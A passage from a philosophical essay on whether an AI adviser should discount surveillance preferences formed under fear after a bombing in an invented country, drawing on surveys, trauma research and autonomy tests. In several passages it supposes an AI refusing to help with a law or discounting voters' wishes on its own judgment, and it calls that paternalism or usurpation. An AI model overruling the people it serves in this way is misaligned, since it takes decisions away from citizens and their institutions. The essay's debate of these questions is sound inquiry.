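Ni Aolain's argument about timing may be the most useful to an AI. She accepts some deference to the executive immediately after an attack, but says that scrutiny should increase as the emergency recedes. Posner and Vermeule also want governments to restore liberty when the danger passes, so in principle they could agree with her. But she says that all the serious research shows emergency powers persisting, while they see no evidence of such a ratchet in the history of American security policy.

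Other critics have asked who bears the burden of the extra security. David Cole, a constitutional lawyer who reviewed the book in *No Reason to Believe* (2008), had long argued that governments protect the majority by sacrificing the liberty of minorities, especially foreigners. Posner and Vermeule respond that a self-interested majority might just as well demand too much liberty. That is possible in theory, but the administration's plan for indefinite detention applied only to foreigners. The American Conservative's *State of Emergency* attacks the book from the right for trusting presidents to behave like statesmen.

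### Perceived threat and anxiety

In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) found reasons to doubt that fear drives the demand for security, which everyone in this dispute has so far assumed. They drew on a telephone survey of 1,549 Americans between October 2001 and March 2002. They distinguished perceived threat, measured mainly by how concerned people were about further attacks, from anxiety, measured mainly by how often people felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened.

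Perceived threat and fear had a correlation of 0.57, but many more people perceived a threat than felt afraid. About 86 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about another attack on the United States, while fewer than a third had felt frightened at least sometimes. The table shows how much the chance of supporting each policy differed between people with low and high levels of each reaction, other things being equal.

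| Policy | Higher perceived threat | Higher anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| A compulsory national identity card | +24 points | +9 points |
| Monitoring ordinary Americans' calls and emails | +16 points | +7 points |
| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 points | +1 point |
| More military action, even with heavy US casualties | +21 points | −14 points |

All four effects of perceived threat were statistically significant, but anxiety's only significant effect was to reduce support for military action. Huddy and colleagues had expected anxious people to want more surveillance, since it might protect them without putting them at risk. The researchers concluded that anxious people avoid danger but do not actively support precautions. Anxious people also knew less about Afghanistan, Islam and Osama bin Laden, although they watched slightly more television news.

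If this is right, people who wanted surveillance in 2001 were mostly acting on a belief about danger, as in Posner and Vermeule's account, rather than panicking. But the survey is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The estimated effect of anxiety on support for monitoring calls and emails was positive and just short of significance, and the gap between it and the effect of perceived threat could easily be due to chance. Perceived threat is also partly emotional, since "concern", like the worry in the pandemic surveys, mixes belief with feeling. *Anxiety in Democratic Life* reports the opposite result, that anxiety increased support for protective and potentially anti-democratic policies on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change.

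### Anger

Anger may matter more than fear or trauma. In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) showed Americans an invented news report of a terrorist attack, which they took to be real. Afterwards, 62 per cent felt more anger than fear and 18 per cent felt more fear than anger. Wayne also had some of the 5,499 participants write about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism, to strengthen that emotion. Both emotions increased support for retaliation, but fear made people keener to stop the attackers from striking again, while anger made them keener to punish.

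The contrast between anger and fear is uncertain because, although anger significantly increased the wish to punish and fear did not, the difference between the two effects was not significant. This may be because the exercise that made people angry also frightened them. Wayne also analysed more than 900,000 tweets from the week after each of sixteen real attacks in the United States. Words expressing anger were significantly more common than words expressing anxiety after nine of the attacks, and less common after four.

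*An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"* (Eadeh and Lambert, 2025) reports three experiments with 2,395 people in which anger played the main part in shifting political preferences to the right after reminders of Islamist terrorism. The shifts were limited to views connected with terrorism and did not extend to issues such as abortion. Eadeh warns in WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) that other threats may have different effects or none.

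Fear plays a larger role in the British evidence. *The emotional effect of terrorism* found that both fear and anger rose sharply in tweets after eight attacks between 2016 and 2020. *Emotions during the Covid‐19 pandemic* reports that both emotions led people to support tighter restrictions. Those who had read about the dangers of the virus probably wanted to avoid infection, while those who had read about rule-breaking seem to have wanted to stop the rule-breakers.

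None of the experiments on anger and terrorism measured support for AI surveillance, so they cannot show which emotion would produce a demand for it. But what an AI should do would depend on the emotion. Frightened people want to be safe, so a less intrusive measure that protected them equally well should satisfy them. Angry people may want someone to suffer, and better information about the risk of another attack won't change that. In the invented country, anger would be especially dangerous because the police would detain people who had not yet committed a crime and so did not deserve punishment.

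### What trauma changes

Fear usually fades when the danger passes, though not always at once. Trauma can last for decades. The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman argued that people ordinarily assume that the world is benevolent, events make sense and they themselves are worthy. According to *Investigation of the Effects of Violence Experience During Political Demonstrations*, traumatic events make people question these assumptions and recognise how vulnerable they are.

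The assumptions people hold after trauma can be more accurate than the ones they held before. *Elements of cultural scripts of trauma sequelae among trauma victims* describes survivors of war and genocide in East Africa, some of whom had fled into churches because they thought nobody would attack them there. They had also believed that everyone in their community was kind, until neighbours and relatives hunted them. These survivors learned something true through terrible suffering, but they could still go wrong by concluding that no neighbour anywhere can be trusted.

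In 1990 a stranger attacked the philosopher Susan Brison on a country road in France, raped her and left her for dead. Her book *Aftermath* (2002) describes how the attack destroyed her sense of who she was, and how she had to rebuild it with the help of people willing to listen. She noticed how hard others worked to explain the attack in a way that let them keep feeling safe. If they were wrong about their own safety, her fear was in that respect more accurate than their calm.

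Survivors of an attack know more than other people about how bad it is and how the police and hospitals treat victims, but surviving one attack tells them much less about how likely the next one is. An AI adviser could therefore give their testimony great weight on the harm and the treatment of victims, and use other evidence to judge the likelihood of another attack. It should also not assume that survivors want harsh measures. Huddy and colleagues found that knowing someone who was hurt or killed on 11 September raised anxiety more than perceived threat, and perceived threat was the one associated with support for surveillance.

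Brison worried that her own book might add to a "prememory" of rape, which teaches girls and women to expect it. In *Oppressive Fear*, Emerick uses this idea to argue that a person can have reason to give up a fear even when it is fitting. He imagines someone who would like to take a painting class but has nobody to go with and is afraid to go alone. She stays home and never becomes a painter, so her fear limits her life even though it may match a real danger.

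In this case fear works much as deprivation does. If the woman eventually tells herself that she never cared about painting, she is like Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The contrast between deprived people who ask for less and frightened people who ask for more therefore holds best just after a shock. Over a lifetime of insecurity, a person may want strict policing and also stop wanting to go out.

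Emerick also considers how fear can harm others, as when a white woman calls the police on a Black birdwatcher who has asked her to put her dog on a lead. He thinks people with fears like hers should work to let them go, and that society should help. But he is writing about what people should do with their own fear, and this doesn't entitle an AI to overrule them. A conflict between a person's fear and her considered judgement also doesn't prove that the fear is foreign to her, since *Emotions, Reasons, and Autonomy* points out that people can act against their better judgement and still act autonomously.

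### Getting used to being watched

Elster's account fits better once the surveillance is running. Before the law passes, people can still hope to keep their messages private. A few years later that option is gone, and wanting it is frustrating. Some may then decide that privacy was never worth much, without noticing why they changed their minds.

Acceptance seems to grow once a measure exists, as it did in Brooks and Manza's survey experiments, but sour grapes are only one possible explanation. People may have learned that the measure works, or that it does less harm than they had feared. They may also take its existence as a sign that experts or their fellow citizens approve of it. Posner and Vermeule tentatively list adaptive preferences among the possible causes of a ratchet, but conclude that the ratchet theory has no convincing mechanism.

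Research on commercial surveillance suggests that many people who put up with being watched have not come to like it. In a survey of about 1,500 Americans for *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper found that 84 per cent wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65 per cent had come to accept that they had little. The researchers described the 58 per cent who agreed with both statements as resigned. Draper and Turow later argued, in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), that companies encourage this resignation, for example by writing privacy policies that are hard to understand.

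Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable found a similar mood in Britain after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed mass surveillance by the American and British governments. The people they interviewed for *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017) were often uneasy about this surveillance but saw no realistic alternative.

Resigned people are closer to Vasanti than to the fox, because they still want privacy but have stopped expecting it. A pollster who asks whether they accept the system may record them as supporters, though they may answer differently if asked what they would choose if they could have privacy back. Some people may have adapted as completely as the fox, but these surveys would not reveal it, since a person who no longer wanted control over her data would give the same answers as one who had never cared about it.

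Rising support for a surveillance system is weak evidence that the public was right to ask for it. This is a problem for expiry clauses, under which people reconsider the system only after living with it for several years.

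## Tests of whether a preference is a person's own

Suppose an AI adviser has to report whether the 16 new supporters of the scanning law hold a preference of their own, which philosophers call an authentic preference. The adviser cannot observe what went on in their heads after the attack, but it can ask them more questions and run experiments. At least seven tests might help.

Each test can reject a preference that is the person's own (a false positive) or accept one that isn't (a false negative). Nobody has an independent list of authentic preferences to check the results against, so the only way to find these errors is to try each test on cases where the answer seems fairly clear.

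### History

John Christman considers a preference authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting at length, and in a variety of conditions, on how it arose. This means that she could still fit the preference into an acceptable story of her own life. Her reflection must also be free of distortion, and Christman's examples of distortions include drugs, intimidation and certain kinds of education. This is the version of his test published in 2009, as described by Gough (2025) in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*.

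To run this test, pollsters would have to interview the same people again. They could show each new supporter her answer from before the attack, describe what she had probably seen and read since, and ask whether she stands by the change. Some of the 16 would say that the bombing had taught them something. Others might be dismayed by how closely their opinions had followed the headlines.

Preferences are hardest to judge when people are still afraid. If fear counts as a distortion, pollsters have to wait until it fades. If it doesn't, a terrified person who approves of her own terror will pass the test. Gough points out that calling a feeling a distortion doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to explain what makes that feeling distorting.

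The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* raises another difficulty, that someone may endorse a desire but not the way others forced it on him. Enoch's kidnapped man who came to love the piano is an example. The 2009 version handles his case fairly well, because its test is whether he disowns the piano playing, not the kidnapping.

Some philosophers judge a preference by how it was formed, regardless of the person's attitude to that history. According to Gough, Elster holds that a preference is authentic only if the person chose it on reflection. Alfred Mele holds that it is authentic only if nothing compelled her to have it. These tests easily become too strict. Gough objects that if social pressure is enough to make a preference fail, the tests will also reject religious feelings, moral convictions and a liking for a particular brand of toothpaste.

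### Openness

Colburn's test is whether the influence behind a preference could work only while it stayed hidden from the person. Researchers could try to find out by telling a random half of the people who hold the preference what had probably changed their minds, then comparing how many in each half still hold it. If far fewer of those who were told still hold it, the influence may have depended on their not knowing about it.

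Supporters who already admit that fear changed their minds would pass, but someone who was swayed by a run of alarming front pages and believes he weighed the evidence might fail.

The experiment works only if the researchers know the true explanation for a preference, and after the 2005 London bombings they could not be sure of it. A false explanation might lead people to abandon a preference they had good reason to hold. People also dislike hearing that someone has manipulated them, and may drop or cling to an opinion for that reason alone. A fair experiment would give the law's opponents an equally unflattering explanation for their view, such as that they live far from any likely target.

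Colburn's test can also reject preferences that seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* describes Bruckner's example of Veronica, a talented tennis player who realises that she will never reach the Olympics and comes to prefer being a local star. The change may happen without her noticing, but Bruckner thinks it is good for her. If she could stay content only by not knowing why her preference had changed, it would fail Colburn's test, even though telling her seems unlikely to benefit anyone.

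### Information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information. Peter Railton similarly defined a person's good as what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. In his example, a dehydrated traveller with an upset stomach longs for milk, which would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

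Their test is the natural one for a public that may have its facts wrong, although neither philosopher was defining autonomy. The 16 would need to know the true risk of an attack, how many attacks scanning would prevent and how many innocent people it would catch. Suppose 200 of the country's 20 million adults are planning an attack. If the AI flags 90 per cent of the plotters and one in a thousand of everyone else, it will flag 180 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people. A supporter who had expected the police to detain mostly terrorists might change her mind.

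Brandt's requirement that information be vivid is a problem here because the answer may depend on what the researchers show last. Film of a wrecked station and an interview with an innocent man who has spent a month in a cell are both relevant, and either could be shown last. Vividness also encourages the neglect of probability that Sunstein describes, so people may not use the most important part of the information, which is how likely each harm is.

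In *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, Superson (2005) objects that oppressed people's desires can pass such tests. A person can be fully informed and free of psychosis and still have what she calls "slavish" desires. For example, Hill's Deferential Wife already believes women are men's equals in mind and body, but she thinks a wife's proper role is to serve her husband, and more facts might not change that. Superson would add a requirement inspired by Kant, under which such desires are irrational for anyone who appreciates her own equal worth.

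That addition would make little difference in the invented country, because a supporter of the scanning law could appreciate her own worth and still vote to have other people locked up. Unlike the Deferential Wife, who undervalues herself, the supporter is more likely to undervalue the people the police will detain.

### A day of discussion in Birmingham

Deliberative events come closest to running the information test on a population. Researchers give ordinary people balanced information and time to discuss it, and record their opinions before and after. The European project SurPRISE, one of the largest such exercises on surveillance, involved about 2,000 people from nine countries, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

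*Developing the Citizen Summit Method* (Dibb, Ball and Degli Esposti, 2025) describes the project's twelve "citizen summits". Participants received a magazine about surveillance, privacy and security in advance. At the summit, they watched a seven-minute film about a technology, discussed it in groups of about eight, and voted with keypads at several points. Each country considered two of three technologies: smart CCTV, smartphone location tracking, and deep packet inspection, which reads the content of messages as they travel over the internet.

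The two British summits took place in Birmingham in early 2014, with 214 people recruited to match the national population. Over the day, the share concerned about their own privacy rose from 35 to 69 per cent. At the end, 30 per cent said they had become more negative about surveillance technologies and 15 per cent more positive, but 90 per cent still believed such technologies improve national security. Sixty-eight per cent thought the intrusion from smart CCTV was justified, and 46 per cent thought the same of deep packet inspection, the technology most like the invented country's message scanning.

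A day of information made people much more worried about privacy but did not turn most of them against surveillance. An AI therefore could not assume that support for scanning would disappear if the public thought harder about it.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The summits had no control group, and participants judged for themselves whether their views had changed. The researchers also had to choose what counted as balanced information, and cut an hour and three quarters of interviews to seven minutes for each film. The summits took place less than a year after the Snowden revelations and did not follow a major attack, so they show how fairly calm people respond to information. Frightened people may respond differently.

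### Endorsement and coherence

Harry Frankfurt's test is whether a person endorses her desire now, regardless of how she came to have it. She is autonomous in acting on the desire if she also wants it to move her to act. An addict fails the test if he craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Pollsters could apply the test by asking the new supporters whether they are glad they now support the law or wish they could feel as they did before.

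The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two standard objections to Frankfurt's view. One is that the second desire seems to need a third to endorse it, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when the person commits herself wholeheartedly and sees no reason to deliberate further. The other objection is that a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire.

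Jonathan Pugh's version, as Gough explains it, requires a preference to cohere with the person's beliefs and other preferences. It has the same problem with manipulation. In one of Mele's thought experiments, professors have neuroscientists brainwash a student called Beth until her mind is just like that of Ann, a more single-minded classmate. Pugh accepts that Beth is autonomous afterwards, although the professors have seriously wronged her.

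Frankfurt's emphasis on wholeheartedness can also count against people who see both sides. Edwina Barvosa-Carter argues that ambivalence is unavoidable for many people who inherit conflicting values and traditions. It is also common in opinions about surveillance. *Beyond the security paradox* (Pavone, Kirstie and colleagues, 2017) reports that 59 per cent of participants across the SurPRISE summits wanted surveillance technologies used routinely, while 67 per cent worried that these were eroding their privacy. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26 per cent must have held both views. These people may have understood the choice better than those who felt no conflict.

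### Tyrannical coherence

Gough argues that a preference may fit with everything else a person wants because it has taken over. Many people with anorexia strongly identify with their desire to lose weight. They may have chosen to diet before they fell ill, and may still endorse the choice after doctors have made them think about it at length. When the desire clashes with others, the others give way. In extreme cases, patients made to face the conflict between losing weight and staying alive say they don't mind dying. Their outlook is then coherent, so they pass Frankfurt's test and Pugh's, and Christman's gives no clear reason to fail them. Gough calls this the problem of "tyrannical coherence".

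Gough's solution is a further condition, "non-tyranny", under which a person decides autonomously only if she is able to resist the influence of any single emotion, desire or value on her decision. Three features can take that ability away:

- **Fixity:** the state barely responds to the person's other beliefs and wishes.
- **Motivational force:** resisting it is an exhausting struggle.
- **Inner influence:** it changes her other beliefs and desires to suit itself, as when a craving persuades someone who has just given up smoking that one cigarette won't hurt.

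A state is tyrannical if it is fixed and has either of the other two features. A sudden urge can also be irresistible without being fixed if the person has no time to reject it.

Fear could work the same way after an attack. A new supporter of message scanning might begin by wanting protection from bombs, then decide that only guilty people need privacy, that critics of the law are naive, and that she never cared about her private messages. By the time a pollster asked, her support for scanning would fit her other beliefs.

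If pollsters had questioned a person before an attack, they could check whether her other values had changed along with the preference in question. A change in all of them is probably unusual, since average views on unrelated issues did not move after the London Bridge attacks. But averages could hide a few people whose whole outlook had changed.

Even a complete change would not prove tyranny, because Gough distinguishes being unable to resist a value from choosing not to. Gough, a vegan, never expects to eat meat but could easily decide to. A survey can show that a supporter kept her view against every argument, but not whether she could have changed it. Gough admits that this is hard to establish even for one patient. Questionnaires can measure how well people manage their emotions in general, but not whether one particular emotion controls them.

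When criteria are vague, assessors' own attitudes influence their judgments. Gough cites a legal scholar who found no recorded case in which a court had let an anorexic patient refuse treatment on the ground that she was capable of deciding. Clinicians and judges, however, seldom think that dependence on alcohol makes a person incapable. An AI that assessed frightened voters might learn similar attitudes from the people who trained it.

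The non-tyranny condition can also exclude motives that most people admire. Gough accepts that the will to live can be tyrannical, and that a parent who cannot help rushing to save a child is not acting autonomously, though this does not entitle anyone to stop her. Many people who demand protection after a bombing want to stay alive and keep their children safe, and some of these understandable demands would fail a non-tyranny standard.

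### Endurance

The simplest test is to wait and ask again. In the invented country, support fell from 56 to 50 per cent within a year. If only new supporters changed their minds, 10 of the 16 percentage points of new support pass the test, which leaves the public evenly divided.

If the government passes the law during the year between polls, the second poll will partly measure habit and resignation. If it delays the law, the plotters have another year to act. An AI could instead use earlier attacks to predict how much support will fade, but the prediction would be unreliable because fear lasted much longer after some attacks than after others.

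A preference can also be short-lived and entirely the person's own. Someone who wants a quarantine during an epidemic and not afterwards has responded sensibly to the danger. But resignation and false beliefs about risk can last for decades. Vasanti's acceptance of her husband's violence would have passed a test of endurance for as long as she saw no way out.

The date of the second interview also matters. If reminders bring fear back, as they seemed to in Afghanistan, an interview on the anniversary of the attack could give a different result from one a month earlier.

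### Wider options

Baber's argument about Vasanti suggests asking people whether they would still want something if they had a better alternative. Pollsters could ask half the supporters only about the scanning law. They could offer the other half a choice between the law and a less intrusive measure, such as scanning named suspects' messages with a judge's permission. They would tell this second group to assume both would prevent the same number of attacks.

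If 12 of the 16 chose the second measure, their choice would show that their aim is safety. That would give the adviser a reason to look for the second measure, but no reason to doubt that the 12 are autonomous or to give their demand less weight.

The SurPRISE results suggest that many people would choose it. Pavone and colleagues found that 69 per cent thought alternatives without surveillance technology should have priority. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 28 per cent of participants wanted both surveillance in routine use and the alternatives to come first, which is nearly half of those who supported routine use. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Surveillance and Privacy* (2014) describes a similar demand for non-technical alternatives across three European projects. But none of this shows that people would accept less protection in exchange for more privacy, and it is easier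 to express a general wish for alternatives than to choose between two actual policies.

People may also care about who does the watching. Degli Esposti, Ball and Dibb (2021), in *What's in it for us?*, analysed the summit votes and found that people who thought the security agencies acted in citizens' interests were more willing to accept all three technologies. For phone tracking and deep packet inspection, they also wanted the agencies to be competent, and critics wanted them to be honest and not abuse their power. These are correlations, and people who like surveillance may think better of the agencies because of it. But a pollster who offered a choice between two measures would have to say who would run each one. Otherwise, people might choose the agency they trusted and give little thought to which measure was more intrusive.

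The alternative must also be as good as it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Srey Mom, a woman once sold into slavery, who partly wanted to remain a prostitute when she had the chance to leave. The community she could have gone to would have ostracised her, so her reluctance does not show that she had come to like her situation. Similarly, a supporter might reject the milder law because she doesn't believe it would keep her equally safe, even if the pollster tells her to assume that it would.

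The AI can learn little from this test about someone who has adapted completely. A man who has come to despise privacy would pass, because he would choose the scanning law even if the alternative were just as safe.

### Content

The last test is whether what a person wants is compatible with basic flourishing. Pollsters cannot apply it by asking the public, because the test is supposed to judge the public's answer. Somebody must first decide what people need to live well and how much surveillance is compatible with that.

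The test is attractive partly because it can detect preferences that mainly serve someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sandra Bartky thought that satisfying a deformed desire mainly benefits a system of domination rather than the person with the desire. An AI could ask whether the scanning law would make its supporters safer or mostly benefit the officials and companies that ran it.

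But defenders of procedural accounts think this gives too much power to whoever defines the good life. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy* (2024) summarises their worry that such a test would deny the autonomy of women who embrace traditional roles, and could justify coercion or disrespect. The test might also reject the choices of hunger strikers and people who climb dangerous mountains.

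Content alone also cannot separate the 16 from the 40 earlier supporters, who want the same law.

### The errors side by side

The table shows what each test would probably find among the 16, with an example of each kind of error.

| Test | Result for the 16 | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Those who stand by the change pass | A believer whose parents and teachers gave him his faith, on the strict versions | A terrified person who approves of her terror |
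| Openness | Those who know that fear changed their minds pass | Veronica, if her contentment depends on not noticing its cause | Someone who is openly in a panic |
| Information | Those who overestimated the danger may fail | Someone whom vivid film talks out of a sound opinion | The Deferential Wife |
| Endorsement and coherence | Those who are glad they changed pass | A voter torn between safety and privacy | Beth after the brainwashing |
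| The same, with non-tyranny | Unknown, because a poll cannot show what people are able to resist | A parent who rushes to save a child | A patient who convinces her doctor that she could resist |
| Endurance | 10 pass, if nobody else changed | Someone who wants a quarantine only during an epidemic | Vasanti, before she saw a way out |
| Wider options | Those who mainly want safety fail | A patient who would rather have a painless treatment | A man who has learned to despise privacy |
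| Content | All 16 pass or all fail, along with the 40 | A hunger striker | Someone whom a lie has led to want something harmless |

### One supporter, different verdicts

Imagine one of the 16 is Ruth, who runs a shop near the station the terrorists bombed. She says openly that the bombing changed her mind, and she is glad it did. She supports scanning only because she overestimates the chance of another attack. A year later, nobody has corrected her and she still supports the law. She would happily swap it for a less intrusive measure that kept her just as safe.

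Ruth passes the tests of history, openness, coherence and endurance. She fails the test of information, because learning the true figure would change her mind, and she also fails the test of wider options. She seems to satisfy Gough's condition, since evidence would ease her fear. Whether she passes the test of content depends on who lists the things that people need.

The tests measure different things, so an AI could not settle the matter by counting passes and failures and would do better to act on each result. Ruth's preference fails the test on information, which gives the AI reason to tell her the true risk. It also fails the test on wider options, which gives the AI reason to look for a milder law. The AI can do both without deciding whether her preference is authentic.

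Philosophers might still disagree about Ruth if they knew more about her. Khader (2020) points out that they disagree about the same examples even when they know the details. Some see a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Marina Oshana treats such a person as a central example of diminished autonomy. They also disagree about a woman who has concluded after careful thought that wives should be submissive.

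### Preferences formed in comfort

Most of these tests would also reject many opinions that people form when nothing frightening has happened. Almost half of the participants in Birmingham said their attitudes to surveillance had changed after a single day of reading a magazine, watching two short films and talking, though they had not necessarily switched sides.

Comfortable people's desires can be as doubtful as frightened people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Paul Benson's description of a college student who has friends, good marks and a full life, yet spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she feels bad about not having "the right look". She might disown that wish if she traced it to the fashion industry. Similarly, an opponent of the scanning law who had never seriously imagined an attack might disown his views if he realised he had inherited them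 from his parents, or if he spent an hour with survivors of a bombing.

An AI that tested only the new supporters would therefore bias the result. Suppose that 13 of the 16 fail the information test. If the AI ignores only those 13, the law loses by 43 to 44. But if it also tests the other voters, and ignores the 4 of the 40 earlier supporters and 6 of the 44 opponents who fail, the law wins by 39 to 38, even though the new supporters failed far more often than the other voters.

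## The objection that discounting such preferences is paternalist

An AI that applied the same standards to every voter would still give some of them less weight, and often the least weight to those who had suffered most. Suppose it counts each new supporter of the scanning law as a quarter of a vote. A woman who came to support the law because her brother died in the bombing would then count for a quarter as much as a man who has never been in danger and has always favoured scanning. If the discount grew with the severity of the trauma, she would also count for less than her less traumatised neighbours.

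If an AI discounted a woman's preference because she formed it under fear, it would decide what she wanted by relying on a theory about what fear does to people, written by someone who had never met her, instead of on her word. She could hardly argue against this, because an AI that treats her wish as a symptom can treat her protest as one too. People who have lived with violence for years would have the same complaint, since they would have the least say in what to do about being unsafe even though they know best what it is like.

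Philosophers call this kind of treatment paternalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, someone acts paternalistically towards a person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. Examples include laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets and a doctor who tells a widow that her husband died instantly when he died slowly. The doctor doesn't force anybody to do anything, so an AI could also be paternalist without using force.

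### Mill and the unsafe bridge

The classic case against paternalism is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own physical or moral good. He allowed other people to warn her, argue with her or beg her to reconsider.

Mill allowed some interference with people who don't know what they are doing. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, he should get a warning and then decide for himself, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly.

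Soft paternalists would stop the man only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows about the bridge. If he knows and still wants to cross, they would let him, even if he means to kill himself. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

Mill's exception for excitement could cover someone running out of the bombed station. But it fits poorly with 16 per cent of a country a month later, when most of those people are back at work and have had weeks to read and argue about the attack.

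Paternalists also differ over which mistakes justify interference. Weak paternalists would interfere only when a person chooses the wrong means to their ends, while strong paternalists would also overrule the ends. A weak paternalist could restrain a man about to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but not one about to jump because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Similarly, a weak paternalist could object to a supporter of scanning who overestimates the danger, but not to one who has come to care less about privacy.

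Mill's record shows how easily a test of competence can be used against people with little power. He excluded whole societies from his principle, and wrote that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their improvement. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India.

### When autonomy requires good conditions

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) finds a similar danger in theories meant to help the oppressed. Some feminist philosophers hold that good social conditions are part of autonomy itself, rather than something that helps people develop it. Marina Oshana, for example, imagines two women who come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process. If one of them lives in a society that gives her no way out, Oshana's account implies that she is less autonomous than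 the other.

Khader objects that such theories make every oppressed person less autonomous than the people who dominate her, simply because she is oppressed. If autonomy entitles people to run their own lives, she is less entitled to run hers, and others have a respectable reason to distrust her decisions and testimony. The usual argument against coercing her, that it violates her autonomy, also becomes much weaker, and forcing new options on her could even count as making her more autonomous.

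The theories also make it easy to overlook the harm interference can do. Khader borrows Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they live on income from a shrine, and that income depends on their visible purity. Closing the shrine to free them would leave them poorer. Outsiders often learn about such harms only by listening to the people who would suffer them.

An account of autonomy that required safety would treat frightened people as less autonomous because of their circumstances, whatever they thought. Under such an account, everyone in a bombed capital would be less autonomous than everyone in a quiet village.

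Oshana replies that bad conditions, not philosophers' concepts, diminish people's autonomy. Khader answers that we have some choice among reasonable concepts and should consider how people will use them. Her argument is weak as a claim about what autonomy is, since a theory can be both true and dangerous. It is much stronger when applied to a rule that an AI should discount these preferences, because the rule would directly give people less say if they were judged less autonomous. Enoch avoids the problem because he denies that a preference's unjust history is in itself a reason to interfere.

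Procedural accounts do not make danger or poverty a defect by definition. But as Khader acknowledges, they may still judge oppressed people non-autonomous more often than others, because some accounts require skills of reflection that nobody encouraged oppressed people to develop. Narayan's own test is much easier to pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would treat a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody is coercing her outright. Nearly all of the 16 would pass, so an AI that used this test would discount almost nobody's preferences. The drawback is that many people who have resigned themselves to terrible lives would pass too.

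### Disbelieving survivors

Discounting a survivor's demand may also wrong her as someone who knows things. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes how a hearer wrongs a speaker when prejudice leads him to give her less credibility than she deserves. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father silences her by saying, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts". He may mean well, and he is right that she is under great strain, but he misses the chance to learn who killed his son.

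In Fricker's other main example, from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a man's fear is used against him. Tom Robinson, a Black man on trial in Alabama for a rape he did not commit, explains that he ran from the house because he was scared. The prosecutor asks why he would be scared if his conscience was clear.

A survivor who demands scanning usually reports what happened to her, predicts that it will happen again, and asks for a law. Only the report and the prediction are claims to knowledge, so only they can expose her to this kind of injustice. Fricker thinks a hearer should believe a speaker as far as the evidence suggests that what she says is true. A hearer would meet that standard by trusting her about the harm and relying on other evidence about the chance of another attack, but would violate it by concluding from her trauma that she was unreliable about everything.

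Fricker's idea gives only limited protection against machines, because she does not count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice. In her example, an ethicist wrongly believes that the man she is talking to is a medic, and gives too little weight to his opinion about ethics. Fricker thinks the ethicist does him no testimonial injustice, even if her mistake came from a careless web search. So if an AI company honestly adopted a mistaken theory of trauma, millions of survivors could lose credibility without suffering testimonial injustice. But prejudice might still affect the AI's judgments. Fricker argues that stereotypes can influence people who don't consciously believe them, and language models learn from a great deal of writing that contains stereotypes.

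### Protecting people who did not ask for it

The law would scan everyone's messages, including those of the 44 per cent who did not ask for it. The charge of paternalism assumes that the AI would be protecting the bereaved woman from herself, but if it refuses to help because the police would detain innocent people, it is not acting for her good and so does not meet the third condition for paternalism. Arguably it does not interfere with her liberty either, since she remains free to show her own messages to the police.

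If the government offered to scan only the messages of people who signed up, an AI that blocked the scheme because the volunteers might regret it would be acting paternalistically. But supporters of the law mostly want the government to scan other people's messages, and few would be satisfied with a voluntary scheme, because terrorists would not sign up.

Mill's principle does not rule that out, since terrorists harm others. He thought the authorities could stop someone who was evidently preparing a crime. He also warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. At the error rates imagined earlier, the AI would flag 180 plotters and about 20,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those the police detained would be plotters. An AI adviser could make that argument against the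 law without mentioning anyone's fear.

But protecting others has to be the AI's real reason. If it would have accepted the same law, affecting the same 20,000 innocent people, if a calm public had supported it, then it is judging the supporters' state of mind, and the bereaved woman's complaint still applies.

Refusing the law could also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as those the next bomb kills. It is also not obvious that an AI may protect a minority from a majority. Many constitutions give that job to courts, with rules about who appoints the judges and which rights they enforce. An AI that took it over would be open to the charge of usurping power rather than of paternalism.

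### Wishes about other people

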